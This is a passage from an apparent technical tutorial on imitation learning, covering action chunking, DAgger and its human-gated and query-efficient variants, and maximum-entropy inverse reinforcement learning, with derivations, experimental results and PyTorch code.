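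The amount of data may also explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues found that chunks helped on the furniture task with 100 demonstrations, but not with 200 or more. Adding human corrections through a variant of DAgger changed the best number of actions only slightly. Zeng and colleagues also note that the expert in the Tool Hang experiment succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs may have made its behaviour look as though it depended on something hidden.

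Lazzati and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. On Libero-90, the advantage of chunks over single-step policies shrank from 39 points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. With a small set of human demonstrations and one or two frames of input, chunks of about half a second are a sensible starting point. With several hundred demonstrations, it is worth training a second policy on eight or more frames and testing both at several chunk lengths, since changing how many actions the policy carries out requires no retraining.

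## DAgger: asking the expert about states the learner reaches

DAgger lets the learner act and has the expert label the states it reaches, including states that no demonstration contains. Action chunks and longer histories make better use of a fixed set of recordings, but they cannot supply these new labels. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to work on top of an ordinary supervised learning method, so it can reuse the training loop from behavioural cloning.

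### The algorithm line by line

DAgger starts with an empty data set D and an arbitrary policy π̂₁. It then repeats five steps for rounds i = 1 to N:

1. Form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each time step, the program carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise.
2. Run πᵢ for one or more rollouts of T steps.
3. Pair every state s in these rollouts with π*(s), the expert's action for that state.
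4. Add the pairs to D.
5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.

After the last round, the program returns the policy that did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues usually set β₁ = 1, so the expert controls the entire first round and the first trained policy is an ordinary behavioural clone. In later rounds, the learner's mistakes affect which states enter the data set D. If the learner steers onto the verge, D gains a picture of the verge labelled with the expert's steering back to the road. The label is the expert's action even when the program carried out the learner's. The old data stay in D because the new policy still has to drive well on the road.

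As with cloning, the validation score should come from each policy's own rollouts.

The theory only requires the average of βᵢ over all rounds to approach zero. The simplest schedule has β₁ = 1 and β = 0 afterwards. Another is βᵢ = p^(i−1), which shifts control gradually to the learner. Ross and colleagues compared these schedules on the platform game Super Mario Bros., where a perfect player would travel about 4,250 units per stage. The best gradual schedule, with p = 0.5, reached 3,030, and the simplest schedule reached 2,980. With p = 0.9, the learner improved much more slowly and was still getting better after 20 rounds.

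A little expert control may have helped because the early learners often got stuck. With β = 0, many of the new examples showed Mario standing in the same place, while an occasional expert action let him reach new states. But the difference is under 2%, and the simplest schedule has no parameter to tune, so it is a sensible default when bad early rollouts do no harm.

### Switching from learner to expert one step at a time

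Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the learner visits. In the cloning bound, J(π*) + T²ε, ε was instead the error rate in the states the expert visits. We can derive a better bound from the learner's own error rate by comparing policies that switch to the expert at different times.

Let π₁:ₜ be the policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Then π₁:₀ is the expert and π₁:ᴛ is the learner, so the difference in cost splits into T pieces:

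J(π̂) − J(π*) = Σₜ [J(π₁:ₜ) − J(π₁:ₜ₋₁)]

The two policies in each piece differ only at step t. The learner controls both until then, so they arrive in the same distribution of states, and the expert controls both afterwards. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at step t, the piece is zero. If they choose different actions, let u be the most that the learner's choice can add to the total cost. The piece is then at most uεₜ, where εₜ is the probability of a disagreement at step t in the learner's states. These probabilities add up to Tε, which gives

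J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The number u measures recoverability. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the expert to the end of the episode. Then u is an upper bound on Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) for every action a and every state s the learner can reach.

If a wrong turn costs 1 and the expert needs three more steps, each costing 1, to get back to the road, then u = 4. With T = 1,800 and ε = 0.01, the learner's extra cost is at most 72. When even an expert can't undo a mistake, such as a robot dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than T²ε.

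A cloned policy can perform badly even when u is small. On the track from the earlier example, the clone errs at 1% of steps on the road but possibly at every step off it, so its error rate in the states it reaches is high. DAgger's repeated rounds are meant to lower that rate.

### Regret and follow-the-leader

To show that the rounds do lower it, Ross and colleagues used the theory of online learning. In this setting, a program chooses a policy in each round and only then finds out the loss function for that round. For DAgger, the loss function in round i is

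ℓᵢ(π) = the average of ℓ(s, π) for s drawn from d_πᵢ

It changes from round to round because the states change. The average regret compares the program's choices with the best single policy it could have used throughout:

regret = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π)

A no-regret method is one whose average regret approaches zero as N grows. One such method, follow-the-leader, always chooses the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. Training on all the data collected so far does this if it finds the best policy in the class.

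With β = 0, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the loss of policy π̂ᵢ on its own states. Let ε_N be the second term of the regret, the loss of the best single policy on all collected states. The average own-state loss of the N policies is then ε_N plus the regret, and the best of the N policies has a loss no higher than this average. For example, suppose four policies have own-state losses of 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.13. If the best single policy averages 0.05 on the same states, the regret is 0.08. As the regret shrinks over further rounds, at least one policy must have an own-state loss close to ε_N or below it.

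Follow-the-leader has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. This is true for linear regression with a penalty on large weights but not for neural networks, for which the theorem is only a guide. The theory also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, far more than the 20 that Ross and colleagues used in practice.

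When β is above zero, the expert's actions make the recorded states differ from those the learner would reach alone. With the gradual schedule, this adds a term to the bound that shrinks as 1/(N(1 − p)). The term is five times as large for p = 0.9 as for p = 0.5, which fits the slow progress on Mario.

The guarantee also depends on ε_N being small. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, constructed a case in which DAgger can settle permanently on the wrong policy. A robot makes three choices between left and right, and its policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left first, then keeps to whichever side it is on. An attempt to go left at the start slips to the right side a quarter of the time.

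"Always left" is the better policy, averaging 0.5 errors per rollout against 1 for "always right". But a demonstration without a slip gives three "left" labels, and one with a slip gives one "left" and two "right". If more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations contain slips, most labels are "right". The learner then always goes right, and every new rollout adds one "left" label and two "right" labels. With five initial demonstrations, the chance of this is 1.6%, and it falls exponentially as their number grows. Behavioural cloning would find the better policy given enough demonstrations. DAgger's regret bound still holds, because "always right" is the better policy on the states that DAgger collected.

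A richer policy class removes this problem, but it can also remove DAgger's advantage. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with behavioural cloning on 100 random grid worlds. DAgger did better when the learner was a linear classifier, but both methods improved at the same rate when the learner used deep decision trees, which could represent the expert. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' theorem that interaction need not help a learner that can represent the expert.

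### The 2011 experiments

In results published in 2011, Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with behavioural cloning and with SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning), an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell. They used linear models that could not represent their experts exactly.

SMILe starts with the expert making every decision. In each round n, it trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture visits, and transfers a share α(1 − α)^(n−1) of the decisions from the expert to that policy. After the last round, it removes the expert and rescales the other shares. The final mixture picks one of the trained policies at random at every time step, including the weak early ones. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first policy, which was trained only on states the expert visited, still makes 11% of the decisions.

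In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart at a fixed speed around a track that floats in space. The learner received the colours of a 25 × 19 image and chose a steering value five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled frames, and the game put the kart back on the track after every fall.

Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person drove nearly the same lap each time and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap. The original clone was still making 11% of its decisions, or about one every two seconds at five decisions a second. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

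For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions exactly. The learner received a description of the 22 × 22 cells around Mario and decided which of four buttons to press. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one. The cloned player often ran up against an obstacle and stayed there until time ran out, and training it on more planner demonstrations did not solve the problem. In DAgger's later rounds, the planner labelled these stuck positions, and the learner learned to get out of them.

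The gain was smaller in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. Accuracy was 82% when the program ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter as an input, and 85.5% with DAgger. Here the program's earlier predictions affect only a small part of its input, so there is less distribution shift to correct.

### A DAgger loop in PyTorch

The function below assumes that the environment has the interface of Gymnasium, a common Python library for simulations, and that the expert is a program. `train` fits a new network with the cloning loop and returns it, and `evaluate` returns the network's average score over several rollouts.

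```python
import random
import numpy as np
import torch

def dagger(env, expert, train, evaluate,
           rounds=20, steps=1000, p=0.0):
    states, labels, executed = [], [], []
    policy, best, best_score = None, None, -float("inf")
    for i in range(rounds):
        beta = p ** i                  # 1 in the first round
        s, _ = env.reset()
        for _ in range(steps):
            a_expert = expert(s)
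            if random.random() < beta:
                a = a_expert
            else:
                with torch.no_grad():
                    x = torch.as_tensor(s, dtype=torch.float32)
                    a = policy(x[None])[0].numpy()
            states.append(s.copy())
            labels.append(a_expert)
            executed.append(a)
            s, _, ended, cut_off, _ = env.step(a)
            if ended or cut_off:
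                s, _ = env.reset()
        policy = train(np.array(states, dtype=np.float32),
                       np.array(labels, dtype=np.float32))
        score = evaluate(policy)
        if score > best_score:
            best, best_score = policy, score
    return best
```

Python evaluates `0.0 ** 0` as 1, so the default `p=0.0` gives the simplest schedule. Some simulators reuse one array for every observation, so without the call to `copy()`, every entry in the list would end up holding the last state.

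The program stores the expert's labels separately from the actions it carried out. Training on `executed` by mistake would give the learner its own actions as labels, so the training loss would be very low but the policy would not improve. The executed actions are still worth storing, because the difference between `labels` and `executed` in one round estimates the learner's error in its own states, the ε in uTε. A policy that takes the previous action as an input also needs the executed action for that input, with the expert's action as the target.

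In TensorFlow, one line replaces the three lines under `else`:

`a = policy(s[None].astype("float32"), training=False)[0].numpy()`

TensorFlow needs no counterpart to `torch.no_grad()` here because this line runs outside a `GradientTape`. This direct call is much faster than `policy.predict` for single states. `train` must build a new `tf.data.Dataset` each round because the old one does not contain the new pairs. The rest of the function is ordinary Python and NumPy and stays the same.

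Some current robot projects also retrain from scratch. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes two rounds of 60 corrected rollouts for each of two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. After each round, the project trains new policies on the original human demonstrations and all the robot data collected so far. A new network can also use normalisation statistics computed from the larger data set.

### People are poor at labelling without control

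A planner can instantly give its action for any state, but a person finds this hard. Laskey and colleagues asked ten people to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching a video at half speed and entering corrections with a mouse. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time. Replacing the last 40 demonstrations with labelled attempts reduced this to about 40%.

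This was partly because people's labels did not match what they did when in control. Five participants gave new demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. Their labels had a correlation with their original commands of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The robot's attempts also led to more awkward positions, some of which required backing up or changing direction sharply.

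*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes the difficulties of labelling live. With β = 0, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. With β between 0 and 1, control switches at random between the person and the learner, which feels like a delay in the steering and can lead people to overcorrect. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes the same oscillations.

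Early rollouts can also be dangerous. Santana notes that a higher β makes them safer, because the expert takes most of the actions while the learner is still unreliable. But the data then contain fewer of the learner's own states, and there is no general way to know in advance which β is a good compromise.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the human expert decide when to take over. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car is in danger. The expert then steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. The program records labels only while the expert is driving, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the learner.

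Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board. All three methods began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Over the first 5,000 recorded test samples, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in the later rounds as β fell.

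HG-DAgger loses some of DAgger's theoretical guarantees. It collects no labels for learner mistakes that the person doesn't step in to correct, and a long intervention can take the robot far from the states the learner would have reached. It also needs someone who can recognise danger and react in time.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) keeps the human takeover but makes the switch less abrupt by blending the person's commands with the policy's. The blend depends on how similar the commands are, how uncertain the policy is and how much the person is intervening. It beat HG-DAgger by at least 30 percentage points on both of its real-world tasks, and in a user study it made data collection faster. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses plain HG-DAgger to improve a large robot model that folds clothes, and uses the share of time under human control to judge whether more corrections are worth collecting. The designer can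 also weight the data after collection. Gao and colleagues describe a system called Sirius that uses the history of interventions to weight each training example.

### Asking only when it matters

With HG-DAgger, somebody has to watch every robot all the time. Other variants call the expert automatically. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the learner's action will differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger extends SafeDAgger by making each intervention last longer, so the person switches tasks less often. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and calls the expert when their actions disagree.

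Disagreement is an imperfect sign that the learner needs help. Two policies may differ because an obstacle can be passed on either side, or because the gripper is in open space where precision hardly matters. They may also agree when the robot is about to fail at a delicate step. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines disagreement with an estimate of risk. A network learns to predict the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for less, and the risk is 1 minus this prediction. The user specifies how often they are willing to intervene, for example at 1% of time steps, and the program sets the disagreement and risk thresholds to match.

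They tested the methods on a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg. Each method began with 30 demonstrations, and cloning received extra demonstrations in place of interventions. The middle columns give averages over successful training episodes, and the last gives successes in 100 tests without help:

| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
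| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but kept them in control longest. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more than twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger. Removing either the disagreement test or the risk estimate reduced its successes to 49.

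Reducing interruptions matters most when one person supervises several robots. In a study with ten participants, each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between interventions. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger, and the participants also found more pairs of cards. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched the robots constantly instead of playing, and the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. For tasks that involve contact, *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) has the robot request help when the measured force differs from the predicted force.

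If the expert can label states afterwards, the program can also wait until the episode ends before requesting labels. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, request a label only for states that are far from those already labelled. They measure the distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state and set a fixed threshold from the first clone's rollouts. At the start, about 93% to 95% of the states exceed the threshold, but the share falls as more states are labelled.

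Over full training runs, this method needed 3% as many labels as DAgger for balancing a double pendulum, 28% for pushing a cylinder with an arm, and 37% for a hopping robot. These totals overstate the method's advantage, because DAgger keeps collecting a label for every state long after the learner has matched the expert. With 1,000 initial examples, the number of labels needed to reach expert level fell from about 1,900 to 160 for the pendulum, but only from 480 to 260 for the arm. On the hopping robot, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer labels than this method, both over full training runs and to reach expert level.

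The experts in these three tasks were trained networks, which can label a past state as accurately as a present one. Teacher models in on-policy distillation of language models can do the same. When the expert is a person, labelling states afterwards brings back the problem that Laskey and colleagues measured. Distance between states is also much more informative for joint angles than for raw camera images.

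### Experts who see more than the learner

In a simulator, the expert can use information that the learner will never have. Researchers call this a privileged expert, and the Mario planner was an early example. The designer can train such an expert by reinforcement learning on the exact positions and speeds of everything in the simulation, then use it to label states for a learner that receives only camera images or other limited observations. *Data-Efficient Multitask DAgger* (2025) trains one such expert for each of several manipulation tasks and combines them into a single camera-based policy, collecting more labels on the tasks where that policy is weakest.

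Song and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning directly on the learner's limited observations, on their walker, dog and humanoid tasks. Without random disturbances in the simulation, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three tasks and took less computing time, even counting the time to train the expert. Cloning the same expert was competitive for the walker but worse for the dog and the humanoid.

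When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motor commands, reinforcement learning improved relative to DAgger and beat it at higher noise levels. Giving the learner more past observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger. DAgger's difficulty fits their theoretical case of a randomly changing environment, in which the learner cannot always tell which of the expert's actions applies.

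A different expert can reduce this problem. When the learner's environment had a fixed amount of motor noise, experts trained with more noise than that produced better learners than the expert trained for that environment. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Song and colleagues attribute it to smoother behaviour, since a learner that confuses two similar states loses less if the expert acts similarly in both.

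Smoothing cannot teach the learner to look for missing information. If a key is in one of two closed drawers, an expert that can see inside them opens the correct one at once. Its labels never include checking one drawer and then trying the other, which the learner needs to do.

People who correct a robot are also privileged experts, because they remember what has already happened. In the furniture task, Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections each. The corrections mostly fixed simple failures, such as missing the hole when inserting the table leg. Where the expert's behaviour depended on memory, the robot still repeatedly paused or aligned the leg, because the corrections depended on the same memory and the policy still saw only two frames.

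## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from behaviour

Behavioural cloning and DAgger copy the expert's actions, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain them. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a new tax on financial transactions. Economists cannot predict its effect from records of how investors trade today unless they also know something about what investors want. A robot designer faces a similar problem when the robot's body or surroundings change.

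### The condition for an optimal expert

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the expert's entire policy, the discount factor γ and the environment's transition probabilities. The learner must find a reward R(s) for each state such that no other policy has a higher expected total reward than the expert's.

Call the expert's action a₁ in every state, and let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state after action a. The vector V holds the expert's expected total discounted reward from each state. It satisfies V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so

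V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R

The expert is optimal if a₁ leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that follow any other action. The current reward R(s) drops out of the comparison because it is the same for every action. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition as P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

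A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because the left-hand side is then zero. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so it is consistent with any behaviour and cannot be used to predict which behaviour will occur.

Excluding the all-zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the behaviour. Suppose an expert can choose between rooms A and B, and always goes to B and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A), which holds when (R(A), R(B)) is (0, 1), (0, 1000), (−3, 2) or (5, 5).

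Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the candidate rewards. They preferred rewards under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the largest margin, which a linear program can find. They also penalised the sum of the absolute rewards, which, as The Gradient explains, leaves only a few states with a non-zero reward. In the two-room example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the largest margin comes from −1 for A and 1 for B, although 0 for A and 1 for B fit the expert's behaviour just as well.

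### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves an easier goal, a policy that does about as well as the expert, whatever the true reward is. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1:

R(s) = w · f(s)

For driving, one feature might indicate whether the car has collided and another whether it is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, and their absolute values add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but were not confident they could specify these weights.

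The feature expectations of a policy are its average discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γ^t f(sₜ)]

Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of a policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same k feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward, even if they choose different actions. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance η of the expert's, then

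|w · μ(π̂) − w · μ(π*)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̂) − μ(π*)‖₂ ≤ η

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has a length of at most 1. The bound holds for every allowed w, so the learner does not need the true weights. For example, suppose the expert's discounted total for the middle lane is 60, the learner's is 59, and the other features match. Their total rewards then differ by at most 1 for any allowed weight on the middle lane, positive or negative.

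The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is η or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some policy on the list comes within η of the expert under the true weights, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or have the program pick one at random at the start of each episode. With suitable probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations are close to the expert's. The program follows the chosen policy for the whole episode, whereas in SMILe it picks again at every time step.

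The number of demonstrations that guarantees this result grows with the number of features, roughly as k log k, and does not depend on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99. For that grid, their worst-case bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95% probability. If the true reward also depends on something outside the features, the learner's performance falls in proportion to the size of the missing part.

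The final reward weights may be very different from the true ones. If the expert is imperfect, there is also usually no single optimal policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, though many different mixtures of policies do.

### Maximum entropy

Suppose a driver can take a paved or an unpaved route and chooses the paved one on 8 of 10 drives. The reward is a weight times a single feature, which is 1 for the paved route and 0 for the unpaved one, so the driver's feature expectation is 0.8. If the driver is assumed to be optimal, no weight predicts this 8-in-10 split. An optimal driver would always take the paved route if the weight were positive and never take it if the weight were negative, while a weight of zero makes the routes equally good and so allows any split.

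In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues modelled the driver's behaviour as a probability distribution over whole trajectories τ instead of assuming it was optimal. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), among the many that match the expert's feature expectations, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

Let f(τ) be the feature totals along trajectory τ. To maximise the entropy, introduce a multiplier θ for the feature constraint and a multiplier κ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

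−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + κ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, since θ · f(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

To fit θ, we maximise the average log probability of the demonstrations. If f̄ is their average feature total, this is L(θ) = θ · f̄ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

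∇L(θ) = f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. L has no local maxima other than the global one, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

For the two routes, the probability of taking the paved one is e^θ/(1 + e^θ). At θ = 0 this is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A step of size 1 moves θ to 0.3, where the probability is 0.57 and the gradient is about 0.23. θ stops changing when the probability reaches 0.8. This requires e^θ = 4, so θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

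Ten drives give only a rough estimate of this weight. The standard error of the 0.8 is about 0.13, and a change of one standard error either way gives weights from 0.7 to 2.5. If the driver had taken the paved route all ten times, the weight would grow without limit, so programmers usually add a penalty on large weights.

For a one-step choice like this, the formula is the logit model from economics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces such models to research on perception and on how people choose between types of urban transport.

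Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and the sharpness of turns. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. They compared the model with three alternatives: the fastest route, maximum margin planning (an earlier method), and a model that chooses each turn according to the best route available after it.

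| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The turn-by-turn model did nearly as well as maximum entropy, so most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. The two models differed more in the probabilities they assigned, with maximum entropy making a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the turn-by-turn model did.

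### Maximum causal entropy

Transitions on a road map are deterministic, so a left turn always leads to the same street. For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method multiplies exp(θ · f(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory τ. This is an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the approximation can fail. A driver can take a long, safe route to a goal with a reward of 1, or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise ends in an accident with a reward of −100. Without discounting, the three outcomes have these weights:

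- safe route: e¹ ≈ 2.72
- shortcut that succeeds: ½ × e¹ ≈ 1.36
- shortcut that fails: ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0

The model therefore predicts successful shortcuts on a third of the drives and almost no accidents. No driver could produce this pattern, because half of all shortcuts end in an accident.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the uncertainty in the driver's choices, given what the driver knows when making them:

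H = E[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

As before, the goal is to maximise entropy while matching the expert's feature expectations. For fixed weights θ, with r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a), the solution is the policy that maximises the expected sum of r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ). This objective is the usual total reward plus a bonus for randomness.

We can find this policy by working backwards from the last step. There, the program maximises Σₐ π(a | s)[r(s, a) − log π(a | s)] over probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives π(a | s) = exp r(s, a) / Σ exp r(s, a′), and the maximum itself is log Σ exp r(s, a′). At earlier steps, an action also leads to a next state whose value the program has already calculated, so r(s, a) plus that expected value takes the place of r(s, a). With a discount factor that applies to rewards and bonuses alike, the result is the soft Bellman equations:

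Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum would give ordinary value iteration. In the shortcut example, Q is now ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5 for the shortcut and 1 for the safe route. The probability of the shortcut falls to about 10⁻²², because the equations average over random outcomes before they exponentiate.

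The soft maximum also depends on how many good options there are. If three routes from A to B each have total reward r, and two of them share the same first turn, the soft value after that turn is log(e^r + e^r) = r + log 2. The shared turn therefore has probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3. The turn-by-turn model from the taxi experiment scores each turn by the best route that follows it, so it gives the two first turns equal probability. The two routes that share a turn then have probability 1/4 each and the third has 1/2, and this split can differ for the trip from B to A.

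The gradient is still the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. If a neural network r_θ replaces the weighted sum, the gradient of r_θ takes the place of the features. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument then no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

A learner that infers a reward can do better than its demonstrator. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues generated five clumsy attempts at hovering a simulated helicopter by adding randomness to a good controller. They inferred a cost function from these attempts and calculated the best controller for it. This controller did better than the demonstrations on the original cost function. In this setting, with quadratic costs, their theory guarantees it does at least as well. A controller from maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the clumsy flights optimal.

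### The tabular algorithm in PyTorch

The program below handles problems with S states, A actions, F features and a fixed horizon T. `P` (S × A × S) holds the transition probabilities, `f` (S × A × F) holds the features, and `start` is the distribution of starting states. `expert` holds the feature totals averaged over the demonstrations.

```python
import torch

def soft_policy(r, P, T):                    # backward pass
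    V = torch.zeros(P.shape[0])
    pi = []
    for _ in range(T):
        Q = r + P @ V
        V = torch.logsumexp(Q, dim=1)
        pi.append((Q - V[:, None]).exp())
    return pi[::-1]                          # first step first

def feature_totals(pi, P, start, f):         # forward pass
    D = start
    total = torch.zeros(f.shape[-1])
    for pi_t in pi:
        visits = D[:, None] * pi_t
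        total += torch.einsum("sa,saf->f", visits, f)
        D = torch.einsum("sa,sax->x", visits, P)
    return total

def maxent_irl(P, f, start, expert, T, lr=1.0, steps=200):
    theta = torch.zeros(f.shape[-1])
    for _ in range(steps):
        pi = soft_policy(f @ theta, P, T)
        theta += lr * (expert - feature_totals(pi, P, start, f))
    return theta
```

`soft_policy` applies the soft Bellman equations from the last step to the first and returns a table of action probabilities for each time step. `feature_totals` starts from the distribution `start`. At each step, it calculates how often the policy takes each action in each state, adds the matching features to the totals, and moves the distribution forward by one step. `maxent_irl` repeats both passes and updates the weights using the difference between the expert's feature totals and the policy's.

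The two-route example is a good test. It has one state, two actions and one step:

```python
theta = maxent_irl(P=torch.ones(1, 2, 1),
                   f=torch.tensor([[[1.0], [0.0]]]),
                   start=torch.ones(1),
                   expert=torch.tensor([0.8]), T=1)
```

With `steps=1` the result is 0.3, and with the default 200 steps it is 1.386.

The code does not discount rewards; adding a discount factor γ requires multiplying `P @ V` by γ and the features of step t by γ^t, both in the demonstrations and in `feature_totals`. All episodes must have the same length, so a goal state needs actions that lead back to it with no further reward. `torch.log(Q.exp().sum(1))` is mathematically equivalent to `logsumexp`, but with 32-bit floats it overflows once a value in `Q` exceeds about 88.

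Automatic differentiation can replace the forward pass. The derivative of the starting value V₀ with respect to θ equals the learner's feature expectations, so a program can minimise V₀ − θ · f̄ with `backward()` and an ordinary optimiser. Comparing this gradient with the one from the forward pass is a simple check for bugs. In TensorFlow, the same computation uses `tf.reduce_logsumexp`, `tf.einsum` and a `GradientTape`.

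### The cost of planning

Each gradient step requires solving a full planning problem, because the learner's feature expectations depend on the best soft policy for the current weights. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 16,384 cells and four actions, the complete table `P` would have over a billion entries and occupy 4.3 gigabytes. With a horizon of 100, 200 gradient steps would require 40,000 sweeps through it. Storing only the few cells that each move can reach makes the grid manageable. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

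The algorithm also needs transition probabilities for actions the expert never took. A program can estimate transition probabilities by counting if the demonstrations include every action in every state, but a careful driver's demonstrations, for example, don't show what happens after steering off a bridge.

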